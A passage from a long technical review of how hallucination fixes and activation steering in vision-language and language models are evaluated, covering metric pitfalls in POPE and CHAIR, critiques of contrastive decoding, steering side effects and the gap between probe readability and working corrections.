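2. Run the unmodified model with greedy decoding. If the baseline picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, anything that makes it less random will look like an improvement.
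3. Try to get the same result with a prompt. Anyone can change a prompt, so an intervention that needs the weights should do better. In the case of MoRAS, the expanded prompt alone cut successful attacks about as much as the full method did.
4. Repeat the intervention with several random directions of the same size, in the same layers and at the same token positions.
5. Count the errors corrected and the correct answers broken separately.
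6. Test abilities that the intervention should leave alone, such as reading text in a picture, and check refusals too. The choice of tests matters. From the 14 tasks in MME, a general benchmark, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) uses only the four most relevant to hallucination. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) casts a wider net that includes MM-Vet and TextVQA, a test of reading text in images.
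7. Measure the cost in time, memory and extra runs of the model. *SteerVLM* (2025), for example, lists as a limitation that its steering method needs additional passes to store activations.

### How POPE can reward more hallucination

Suppose a POPE-style test asks about 500 objects that are present and 500 that are absent, and an intervention makes the model more inclined to answer "yes" to every question. The counts in this table are invented.

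| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects, "yes" (correct) | 400 | 450 |
| Present objects, "no" (missed) | 100 | 50 |
| Absent objects, "yes" (hallucinated) | 50 | 90 |
| Absent objects, "no" (correct) | 450 | 410 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 86% |
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.865 |

The F1 score uses only the first three rows:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct yes}}{2\times\text{correct yes}+\text{false yes}+\text{missed}},\qquad \frac{800}{950}=0.842,\qquad \frac{900}{1040}=0.865$$

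Accuracy and F1 both rise, but the number of hallucinations also rises, from 50 to 90. Reporting only the two scores would make this result look like an improvement.

Counting corrected and broken answers separately shows the problem. The push towards "yes" corrected 50 answers and broke 40, a net gain of ten. If each of those 90 changes had been equally likely to help or harm, the two counts would typically differ by about $\sqrt{90}\approx 9.5$, so the gain could easily be luck. The increase in hallucinations is much harder to attribute to chance, because all 40 changes on absent objects were from "no" to "yes".

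*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also reports the yes-ratio gap, which is the difference between the share of "yes" answers and the correct share. In the invented example, the share of "yes" answers rises from 45% to 54% when it should be 50%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, and the change would also be an improvement by this measure.

A better comparison makes both models answer "yes" equally often, which a researcher can do by adding the same amount to the unmodified model's "yes" score on every question. If the modified model still answers "yes" about fewer absent objects, it is better at telling present objects from absent ones.

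### Comparing captions of different lengths

CHAIR has a similar weakness, because it favours short captions. Suppose each mentioned object has an independent 7% chance of being absent from the picture. Among captions that mention $n$ objects, the share with at least one absent object is then $1-0.93^n$, which is 52% for ten objects and 30% for five. An intervention that cut the number of objects mentioned from ten to five would therefore appear to prevent two fifths of the faulty captions, although the model would be no more reliable about any object.

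A model probably mentions the most obvious objects first, so shortening a caption may remove its least reliable part. This would also lower the per-object score.

Researchers can limit the original and modified models to the same number of words, but a low limit leaves the later parts of long captions untested. They learn more by reporting how many of the pictured objects each set of captions mentions and comparing hallucination rates at similar coverage. VTI's results remain fairly good by this standard.

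*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) finds that the methods with the best hallucination scores are often the most conservative, not the most informative. The hallucination metric CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object annotated in the COCO dataset, so a model could invent a lampshade or a cufflink without affecting its score.

### What contrastive decoding changes

Contrastive decoding, which uses a second, degraded run to weaken the language prior, is the best-studied example of how these problems arise. If $v$ is the real picture and $v'$ the degraded version, the score for each word $t$ becomes

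$$z_{\text{new}}(t)=(1+\alpha)\,z(t\mid v)-\alpha\,z(t\mid v')$$

With the usual $\alpha=1$, this is twice the score from the real picture minus the score from the degraded one.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) makes the degraded version by adding noise to the picture. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt and leaves the picture unchanged. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that seem least important in the early layers. All three also apply a plausibility constraint, which removes any word whose probability on the original picture is less than $\beta$ times that of the most likely word, where $\beta$ is usually 0.1.

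Suppose a model is asked whether an object is in a picture, and it answers "no" because "yes" scores 0.5 below "no". Noise makes objects harder to recognise, and on a noisy copy of the picture "yes" scores 3 below "no". Doubling the first difference and subtracting the second gives $2\times(-0.5)-(-3)=2$, so the answer changes to "yes". The calculation is the same whether or not the object is in the picture, so the new answer can be wrong.

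Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE's random questions, the model said "yes" 39.2% of the time with real pictures and 28.2% of the time with VCD's noisy ones, so subtracting the noisy run pushed answers towards "yes". When asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture, the model wrongly answered four, and with more noise its answer dropped to three, then two, then zero. The noise was hiding fruit instead of exposing a prior that VCD could subtract, and VCD still answered four.

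They compared VCD with two sham methods that have nothing to do with reducing hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other outputs "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. Because half the objects are present, the last column equals the share of "yes" answers minus accuracy, plus 50.

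| POPE questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 87.1 | 39.2 | 2.1 |
| Random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 7.8 |
| Random | "Yes" prompt | 87.6 | 40.2 | 2.6 |
| Random | "Yes" when close | 89.6 | 44.2 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial | None | 83.6 | 42.6 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial | VCD | 81.9 | 53.1 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial | "Yes" prompt | 83.7 | 44.0 | 10.3 |
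| Adversarial | "Yes" when close | 83.6 | 50.1 | 16.5 |

On the random questions, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points but almost quadrupled the rate of hallucinated objects. The rule of answering "yes" in close cases had higher accuracy than VCD and fewer hallucinations. On the adversarial questions, VCD lowered accuracy and more than doubled hallucinations.

The shams didn't match contrastive decoding everywhere. On adversarial questions about pictures from another dataset, A-OKVQA, both shams scored about 75% with the 13B model, compared with 79.4% for VCD. VCD's effect there evidently differed from that of the shams, but it still scored below the unmodified model, which scored 80.3%.

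### The baseline that samples at random

Yin and colleagues identify two causes of the gains on POPE: the push towards "yes" and the plausibility constraint, which matters when the baseline samples its answers at random.

In one example, the model is asked whether there is a cell phone in a picture that doesn't contain one. It gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "no", while random sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, a word needs a probability of at least 9.12% to remain a candidate. This constraint removes "yes", so sampling also always answers "no", without any contribution from the second run on a degraded picture.

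Yin and colleagues tested the constraint alone on POPE questions about pictures from the GQA dataset. On the adversarial set, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 75.1% with random sampling, 76.3% with the constraint added and 76.4% with full VCD. They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains, which fits these figures. On the random set, however, the constraint accounted for 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain. Part of the rest may come from doubling the real picture's scores, which can also make sampling less random.

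Plain greedy decoding did better than all of these, scoring 80.9% on the adversarial set and 89.4% on the random set. VCD with sampling reached 86.6% on the random set. A paper that compared VCD only with random sampling would report a gain, even though switching off sampling would have helped more.

VCD also worsened results outside POPE. With greedy decoding throughout, it raised the share of captions mentioning an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4% and lowered the MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390.

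### Constants and random noise as controls

A general push towards "yes" could still carry useful information if it were weaker for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), using LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions. For the questions that the model answered "yes" (3,453 correctly and about 260 wrongly), they measured how much each method changed the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores.

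VCD moved hallucinated answers towards "yes" by 3.32 on average, and correct ones by 3.60. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further in the wrong direction. The size of the shift barely distinguished hallucinations from correct answers, with an AUC of 0.523. An artificial correction based on a probe for the object's presence scored about 0.89, so the test was sensitive enough to detect a difference.

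In a simpler and more informative control, they discarded the degraded run and added the same constant to the "yes" score on every question. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. They chose this constant on the test questions, so its accuracy is slightly overestimated. But when they used the average size of VCD's own adjustment as the constant, accuracy was still 86.5%. The variation in VCD's adjustment from question to question, which is the only part that could depend on the picture, therefore lowered accuracy.

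Bendre and colleagues are less convincing when they reject SID on the same grounds. SID raised the "yes" scores of hallucinations by 1.61 on average and those of correct answers by 3.11, and its AUC was 0.691. Subtracting 2.4 from every "yes" score would then lower the scores of hallucinations by about 0.8 on average and raise those of correct answers by 0.7, as a correction should. They argue that the relationship is too weak to use, since whether an answer was a hallucination explained under 3% of the variation in how much SID changed its score. But hallucinations made up only 7% of the "yes" answers, and a group that small can't explain much of the total variation even if it differs clearly from the rest. A fairer test would compare SID plus a tuned constant with the constant alone.

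They also tested captions, using 500 COCO images. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

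VCD and SID both include the constraint, but they did worse than the constraint alone in five of the six comparisons. Greedy decoding performed best on every model.

For their last control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive term in LLaVA-1.5 with random noise of the same average size and spread. Noise matched to VCD gave a rate of 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD, and noise matched to SID gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID. The noise itself probably didn't help, because 51.4% is less than one standard error (about 2.2 points for a rate near 50% with 500 captions) from the 53.4% that the constraint achieved without noise. The control does show that VCD's changes to the scores were no better than arbitrary ones.

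Contrastive decoding also raised the scores of most of the hallucinated objects that appeared in the captions. This is weak evidence, because objects whose scores it lowered a lot were less likely to appear in them. Among the ten most likely words at each step, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones, on average, in all three models. SID may therefore use some information about the picture, though not enough to beat greedy decoding.

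There appears to be no published reply to either critique from the VCD, ICD or SID teams. *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which VCD lowered InternVL-2.5's POPE score from the unmodified model's 89.0. That paper proposes a competing method, which neither critique does.

The evidence is strong against VCD and weaker against SID, and it doesn't cover the newer contrastive methods. Bendre and colleagues also ran the question-by-question analysis on only one model. But the results affect how to read much of the other research on hallucination, because many papers use VCD as a baseline, and a new method that beats VCD may still do worse than the unmodified model with greedy decoding.

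### Steering against a prompt

Steering vectors need the same scrutiny, and the broadest comparison so far covers text-only language models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test suite called SteerScope and applied it to 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Nineteen of the methods change the model's activations, two use prompts, and two use fine-tuning.

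The task was to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. Another language model rated how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. The side-effect score is the average loss across 11 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, fluency, social bias and refusals, with each loss expressed as a fraction of that measure's full scale. A score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the full scale.

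No activation method had a stronger effect than the main prompting method without larger side effects. The table shows some of the results for the 2B model, with all changes on the 0–2 scale. A-PSR is a learned steering method applied in every layer, and DiffMean is the ordinary difference of means described earlier.

| Method | Rise in concept rating | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
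|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR produced the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but the prompt did less damage to other qualities of the output. DiffMean, of these methods the one most similar to the vectors used in most vision-language papers, had a much smaller effect than the prompt and did more damage to both relevance and fluency.

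The result doesn't depend much on how the 11 measures are combined. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

Side effects also grew on unfamiliar inputs. With most methods, the concept still appeared about as often when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, but relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods compared. A test set that resembles the tuning set would not show this drop.

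The comparison may favour prompting, because a prompt can directly ask a model to mention a concept. A prompt can also ask a model to look at the banana before naming its colour, but if the prior overrides the evidence inside the model, the request may change nothing. Yang and colleagues also applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which may not suit all of them. SteerScope didn't include the method from *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates hidden states instead of adding a vector. That paper reports that benchmark accuracy mostly held at every steering angle, except in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B.

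For vision-language models, the nearest equivalent is *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, which tests six methods on three models and three benchmarks. On MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the image, the methods' effects were inconsistent or negative, and the same method could help one model or type of question and harm another. The study covers methods that act during decoding, so it doesn't show how steering vectors compare with a prompt when the input includes an image.

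### Forecasting side effects

No test can cover every ability, so it would help to predict which ones a steering vector is likely to affect. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

They first measured the side effects of steering. For each behaviour they could steer reliably (47 to 52, depending on the model), they generated answers at five steering strengths and had another language model rate all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 answers per model. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, which means steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was only 0.20–0.25 points, but the largest in the 4B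 model exceeded one point. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points, so these effects don't come from disturbing the model alone.

Much of the variation was in whether steering made answers more elaborate or more terse. If steering vectors do the same in vision-language models, a vector for something unrelated to vision could lower a CHAIR score just by shortening the captions.

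The side effects often depended on which of two behaviors was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The overlap between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict both effects correctly. In these experiments, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%.

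A small overlap with the refusal direction is poor evidence that a vector is safe. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that overlap predicted the success of attacks very well, but they tested only about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues tested many more and found no positive correlation between a vector's overlap and its measured effect on refusals. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Ong and colleagues rated refusals on ordinary and borderline requests instead of measuring successful attacks.

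Their forecast takes account of what the layers do to a vector after a researcher adds it. It uses two components, both fitted to between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model. A matrix $W$ predicts the hidden state a few layers later from the state at the steering layer. A linear probe $r_j$ reads behaviour $j$ from that later state. For a steering vector $v_i$, the predicted effect on behaviour $j$ is

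$$\hat M_{ij}=(W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Suppose $v_i=(1,0)$ and $r_j=(0.2,1)$. Their dot product is 0.2, which suggests that steering will increase the behaviour. If the layers in between turn $v_i$ into $(0.8,-0.5)$, the dot product with $r_j$ becomes $0.16-0.5=-0.34$, so steering should reduce the behaviour.

For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting which behaviours would change most. Each behaviour's average change under other steering vectors was a more accurate predictor, but measuring it requires the steering experiments that the forecast is meant to avoid. The evaluation covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could read reliably.

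The forecast gets the direction wrong in a quarter of cases, so researchers can use it to choose what to test first but not to replace testing. Applying it to a vision-language model would require probes for visual skills, such as counting or reading text, and a $W$ fitted to ordinary answers about pictures. The effects of steering image tokens may be harder to forecast, because attention spreads the change to the query tokens and the last token, while $W$ describes only how a vector changes as it passes through the layers.

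## Why a known mechanism may still not yield a correction

Most attempts to repair a model from the inside rely on the same inference. A probe finds the banana's blue in the hidden states, so the model has the evidence. Patching shows which tokens or heads carry it, so an engineer edits those, and the answer should change from "yellow" to "blue". The inference can fail in at least four ways:

- The model doesn't use the fact that the probe reads, or the probe has learned to read something else.
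- The component matters, but others compensate when someone changes it, as when Salazar and colleagues blocked one pathway and Qwen3-VL used another.
- The edit corrects some answers and breaks about as many others.
- A simpler method, such as a prompt, works just as well.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from language models that take no images.

### A readable fact that the model doesn't use

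*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes three easily confused claims. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on new examples of the kind it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, gives the right value after researchers change the inputs that the property depends on. It is steerable if moving the hidden state along the probe's direction affects the model in the same way as changing the input itself. For example, a colour probe trained on ordinary fruit could pass the first test by recognising bananas, but fail the second when the banana is blue.

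Information can even reach the last layer without affecting the answer. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026), probes on the final layer of one vision-language model identified object categories 79.2% of the time, where chance is 1.4%. The paper argues that a language model amplifies only the kinds of information that its text training rewarded. In two speech models, the layers roughly doubled the information about which words were spoken but reduced information about who was speaking. Strengthening a signal will probably have little effect on the answer if no later computation turns that signal into words.

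Steering can also mislead. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. The model had two opposite answers to choose from, so guessing gives 50%. They trained probes to read the right answer, then amplified the above/below signal in layers 20–24. They then replaced the picture with a plain grey image and again measured the model's accuracy and the gain from the edit. The table gives percentages, with gains in points.

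| Relation | Probe | Model | Model, grey image | Gain from the edit | Gain, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 | +3 | about 0 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 | +21 | +19 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 | none | about 0 |

The probe read the above/below answer almost perfectly, but the model rarely used that information. A simple edit raised above/below accuracy from 59% to 79% and barely affected left and right. However, the last column shows that the edit helped almost as much when the model had no picture, so it can't have worked by improving the model's use of the picture. Replacing the picture with a real one from a different question also left above/below accuracy nearly unchanged.

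Liao and colleagues conclude that the edit amplified a default towards "above", but that would have lowered the share of "below" pairs answered correctly, and the edit raised it from about 40% to about 70%. A probe also reached 94% accuracy, which it couldn't have done from a default that is the same for every question. The objects' names may instead indicate the answer, since a lamp is usually above a floor, and the edit may have helped the model use that information. Training the probe on runs with a grey image would test this.

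The model's errors about depth have a different cause. Its accuracy was below chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so it was using a real visual cue with the wrong sign. This diagnosis is unusually specific, but it didn't lead directly to a repair. The best linear edit brought accuracy to only about 47%. Reversing every answer would have given about 68%, but that isn't a safe general rule because the same models answer other kinds of depth question correctly. A small trained edit at a layer identified by causal tests did work.

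Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, report a gap between hidden states and answers in models that process video and sound together. They questioned the models on 500 film clips, and some questions contained one wrong detail, such as calling a maroon shirt blue. Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details, though probes on the last token could detect false premises with up to 86% accuracy. Much of that accuracy didn't depend on the clips. For visual details, the probes did only 3–7 points better than text-only baselines after the researchers removed what the text could predict.

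For sounds, the corrected accuracy was 66–70% in five of the models. Two thirds of the premises in each probe were true, so always answering "true" would have scored 67%. These five models may therefore have encoded little usable evidence about the sounds, in which case their failure was partly perceptual. The evidence for a visual signal is stronger.

### When an edit has no effect

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting the direction a probe uses to read a fact usually leaves the fact in the model's states. A new probe trained on the altered states recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. A model whose accuracy stays the same after the deletion may therefore still need the fact.

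Suppose a hidden state stores the amount of blue, $b$, twice, as $(b, 2b)$, and a probe reads only the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, 2b)$, from which a new probe or the model's later layers can still recover $b$. The model may therefore still use the colour even if its answer doesn't change after the deletion. A changed answer wouldn't show that the model depends on the colour either, because $b$ is still available and the change may come from losing something else that the deleted direction carried.

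A more thorough way to delete a variable is to train a probe, remove its direction, train another probe on what remains, and repeat. Jiang compared this with deleting the same number of random directions and found that most of the task performance depended on representations that had seemed to have no effect. In every pretrained model studied, the layer where a variable was easiest to read was different from the layer where deleting it did the most damage. A developer who edits the layer with the best probe score may therefore miss the layer that matters most. The method removes only what linear probes can find, so information stored nonlinearly would remain.

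The result can also depend on how a researcher builds the vector. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tests a direction that separates hidden states for images from hidden states for text. Removing it affected text-only reasoning in nine model configurations. In Chameleon-30B, removing the standard version of the direction had no such effect, but removing a version built from complete sequences, in the form the model normally receives, did. A researcher who had tried only the standard version would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use this distinction.

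A model can also compensate internally for an intervention. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered models away from naming a visual concept and found that internal activity for the concept rose sharply, which they interpret as compensation. Someone who checked only the output would have thought the concept was gone. They also found that models recognised geometric relations but didn't perform the later steps needed to solve the problem, so strengthening the recognition would be unlikely to help.

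Some readable signals do affect the answer. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), prompts about the front object in a picture strengthened that object's attributes in the image tokens. Blocking this change in only the final layers still altered the model's confidence in its answer. The prompt can change the image tokens only if they can attend to it, which the causal mask prevents when the picture comes first.

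### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) first stated the problem clearly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They studied GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts it could complete correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. To find where the model stored each fact, they added noise to the subject's name, then restored the feed-forward outputs in a few layers at a time. The tracing effect is the fraction of the correct answer's lost probability that returned, like the restoration score used for images.

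They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model give a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{new answer})-P_{\text{original}}(\text{new answer})}{1-P_{\text{original}}(\text{new answer})}$$

Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, though they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

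Those figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME almost never failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This left few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the variance explained by the layer probably comes from the difference between the last layer and all the others. A researcher could also read the result as good news for editing, since it works at nearly any layer.

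Their further experiments are better evidence. They added three more editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of chosen layers, and four more goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to restore a fact despite noise in the subject's name, a goal that closely copies the tracing experiment and has little practical use.

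Hase and colleagues suggest that finding where a fact is during a normal run, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where an edit will override it. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a strong enough change at one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others.

The study covers permanent weight changes in two fairly small text models, so it doesn't show that route-tracing is useless for test-time interventions on images. But InternVL2 shows the same kind of mismatch, since its 3.8-point steering gain came from a layer far from the one the logit lens had highlighted. Tracing did help with the broader choice of which token to target. ROME works better when it targets the last token of the subject's name, which tracing had identified as important. Studies of the route from image to answer also compare groups of tokens, so they may be more useful for choosing between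 image and query tokens than for choosing a layer.

### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested the whole inference on medical triage, using text-only models. Of their 400 short patient messages and case descriptions, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B detected only 65 of these (45%), but a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers concluded that the model encodes nearly everything it needs, and tried four methods of correcting the missed hazards.

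The first method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can override. For each case, it changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard. The other three methods used Qwen. One trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average value in detected cases. Another, which the paper calls activation patching, added the average difference between detected and missed hazards at layer 22. The last did nearly the same thing at layer 23, using what the paper calls a truthfulness separator vector.

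| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
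| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best vector left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. Basu and colleagues take the results to suggest that steering hidden states has fundamental limits. That conclusion holds only if the probe measured something like the model's own recognition of hazards and the interventions were a fair test.

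### What the triage probe measured

The cases came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 were hazards, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme, of which only 12 were hazards. A classifier that recognised only the source, and labelled everything the physician wrote as hazardous, would therefore do well:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{source}}=\frac12\left(\frac{132}{144}+\frac{188}{256}\right)=\frac{0.917+0.734}{2}\approx 0.83$$

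Basu and colleagues report the models' own detection rates separately for each source, but they report no probe results within a single source and don't list this omission among the study's limitations.

The source of the cases can't explain the whole result, though. There are $144\times256=36{,}864$ ways to pair a hazard with a harmless case, and an AUC of 0.982 means that the probe ranks about 660 of those pairs wrongly. The physician wrote both cases in $132\times68=8{,}976$ of all the pairs. Even if every mistake fell among these, the AUC within that set would be about 0.93. The same calculation for the real messages, which form only 2,256 pairs, gives a minimum of about 0.71. Both figures assume that the AUC covers all 400 cases together. The probe therefore worked well on the physician's cases, but its performance on real messages is uncertain.

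More seriously, the AUC was already 0.96 at layer 0, before most of the model's computation. The researchers averaged the hidden states over all the input tokens, and at that depth the average mostly reflects which words the text contains. The probe may have learned from the physicians' labels that words about overdoses or allergic reactions go with hazards. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone would show how much the model's processing adds.

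The reported gap is also misleading. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98.2% AUC to get 53 percentage points, but AUC and detection rate measure different things. In terms of accuracy, the probe was right on 96% of cases and Qwen on 70%. Part of the remaining gap comes from how they scored the answers. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", while Qwen often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined search, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%.

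### Whether the corrections had a fair test

The refined search suggests that about half of the 79 misses may have been adequate answers whose wording the original search didn't recognise. Basu and colleagues reply that the original search treated steered and unsteered answers alike. But they built the steering vector from the difference between "detected" and "missed" cases, so it may partly represent a difference in wording. If so, some of the 19 corrections could be answers that gave the same advice as before but used a phrase on the search list.

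They also built the best vector from the same cases on which they tested it, and chose its strength from five values. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, the random direction caused a net loss of six correct detections, while the separator vector had a net gain of ten, so the direction does seem to matter. They don't report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model flagged as hazardous. A vector that pushed every answer towards "urgent" would correct misses and break few detections, but it would also flag more of those harmless cases.

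The autoencoder was a poor test of feature steering. It had 16,384 features but only 62,662 training tokens, fewer than four for each feature, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once. With so many active together, the features are unlikely to separate concepts cleanly. The researchers identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but because most hazards came from one source, some of these features may represent the physician's writing style.

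Steering these features changed no results at all, which is also strange. Basu and colleagues say later layers compensated. But their method replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few answers. Changing random features had no effect either. A coding error that stopped the edit from reaching the model would produce the same result. The study has no positive control, such as an extreme edit through the same code that visibly changes the output.

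In the concept experiment, too many results changed. The average concept in Steerling had a value of about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so setting random concepts to zero should have had little effect, but it reversed the result in 55 of 132 cases. Steerling chose its words at random according to their probabilities, so even a tiny change could lead to a different answer. Drawing a new answer for each case at Steerling's usual detection rate of 36% would correct about 30 misses and lose about 30 detections on average, close to the observed 26 and 29.

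Running the unmodified model again with a different random seed would have shown how much of this was noise. Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. An experiment on such a model can't show whether concept steering works in a competent one.

The study does support a narrower claim, that an excellent probe did not guarantee a good correction, even when the researchers could use the answers to choose the layer and strength. Basu and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that it will. Their experiments, including the flaws, are a good reason to ask for such evidence.

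### Judging interpretability by its use

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) accepts that much of the field has had little practical effect, but argues that the field mainly lacks suitable evaluation criteria, not new methods. The paper calls work actionable if its insights about a model guide people towards goals outside interpretability, such as better accuracy or safety, through actions they would not otherwise have taken.

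That last condition is hard to meet. In REVIS, a search found the layer, so that choice can't be credited to the map of the route. Back-patching better meets the condition, because a finding about timing led Nikankin and colleagues to move image states to earlier layers.

Orgad and colleagues rate work by how precisely it describes an action and how well it tests whether the action helps. By these measures, Salazar and colleagues' work on pathways is still at an early stage. It suggests which tokens to edit for which kind of question, but someone still needs to compare an edit chosen this way with the same edit applied elsewhere.

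The paper groups the barriers into incentives, methods and deployment. Journals and conferences accept interpretability papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss a working application as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. Many studies examine small models and single-word predictions, whereas people use models to write long answers. Too few compare their method with alternatives from outside the field, and the tools require expertise that most potential users don't have.

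For interventions that change a model's output, Orgad and colleagues propose four criteria:

1. The method does better than ordinary alternatives, such as prompting or light fine-tuning.
2. Changing the identified component has the effect that the explanation predicts.
3. The finding holds for other inputs, random seeds, model designs and sizes.
4. The change leaves unrelated abilities intact.

An explanation intended for users has to improve their decisions, and testing whether it does usually requires an experiment with people. For regulators, Orgad and colleagues would measure whether a method makes audits and other oversight more feasible.

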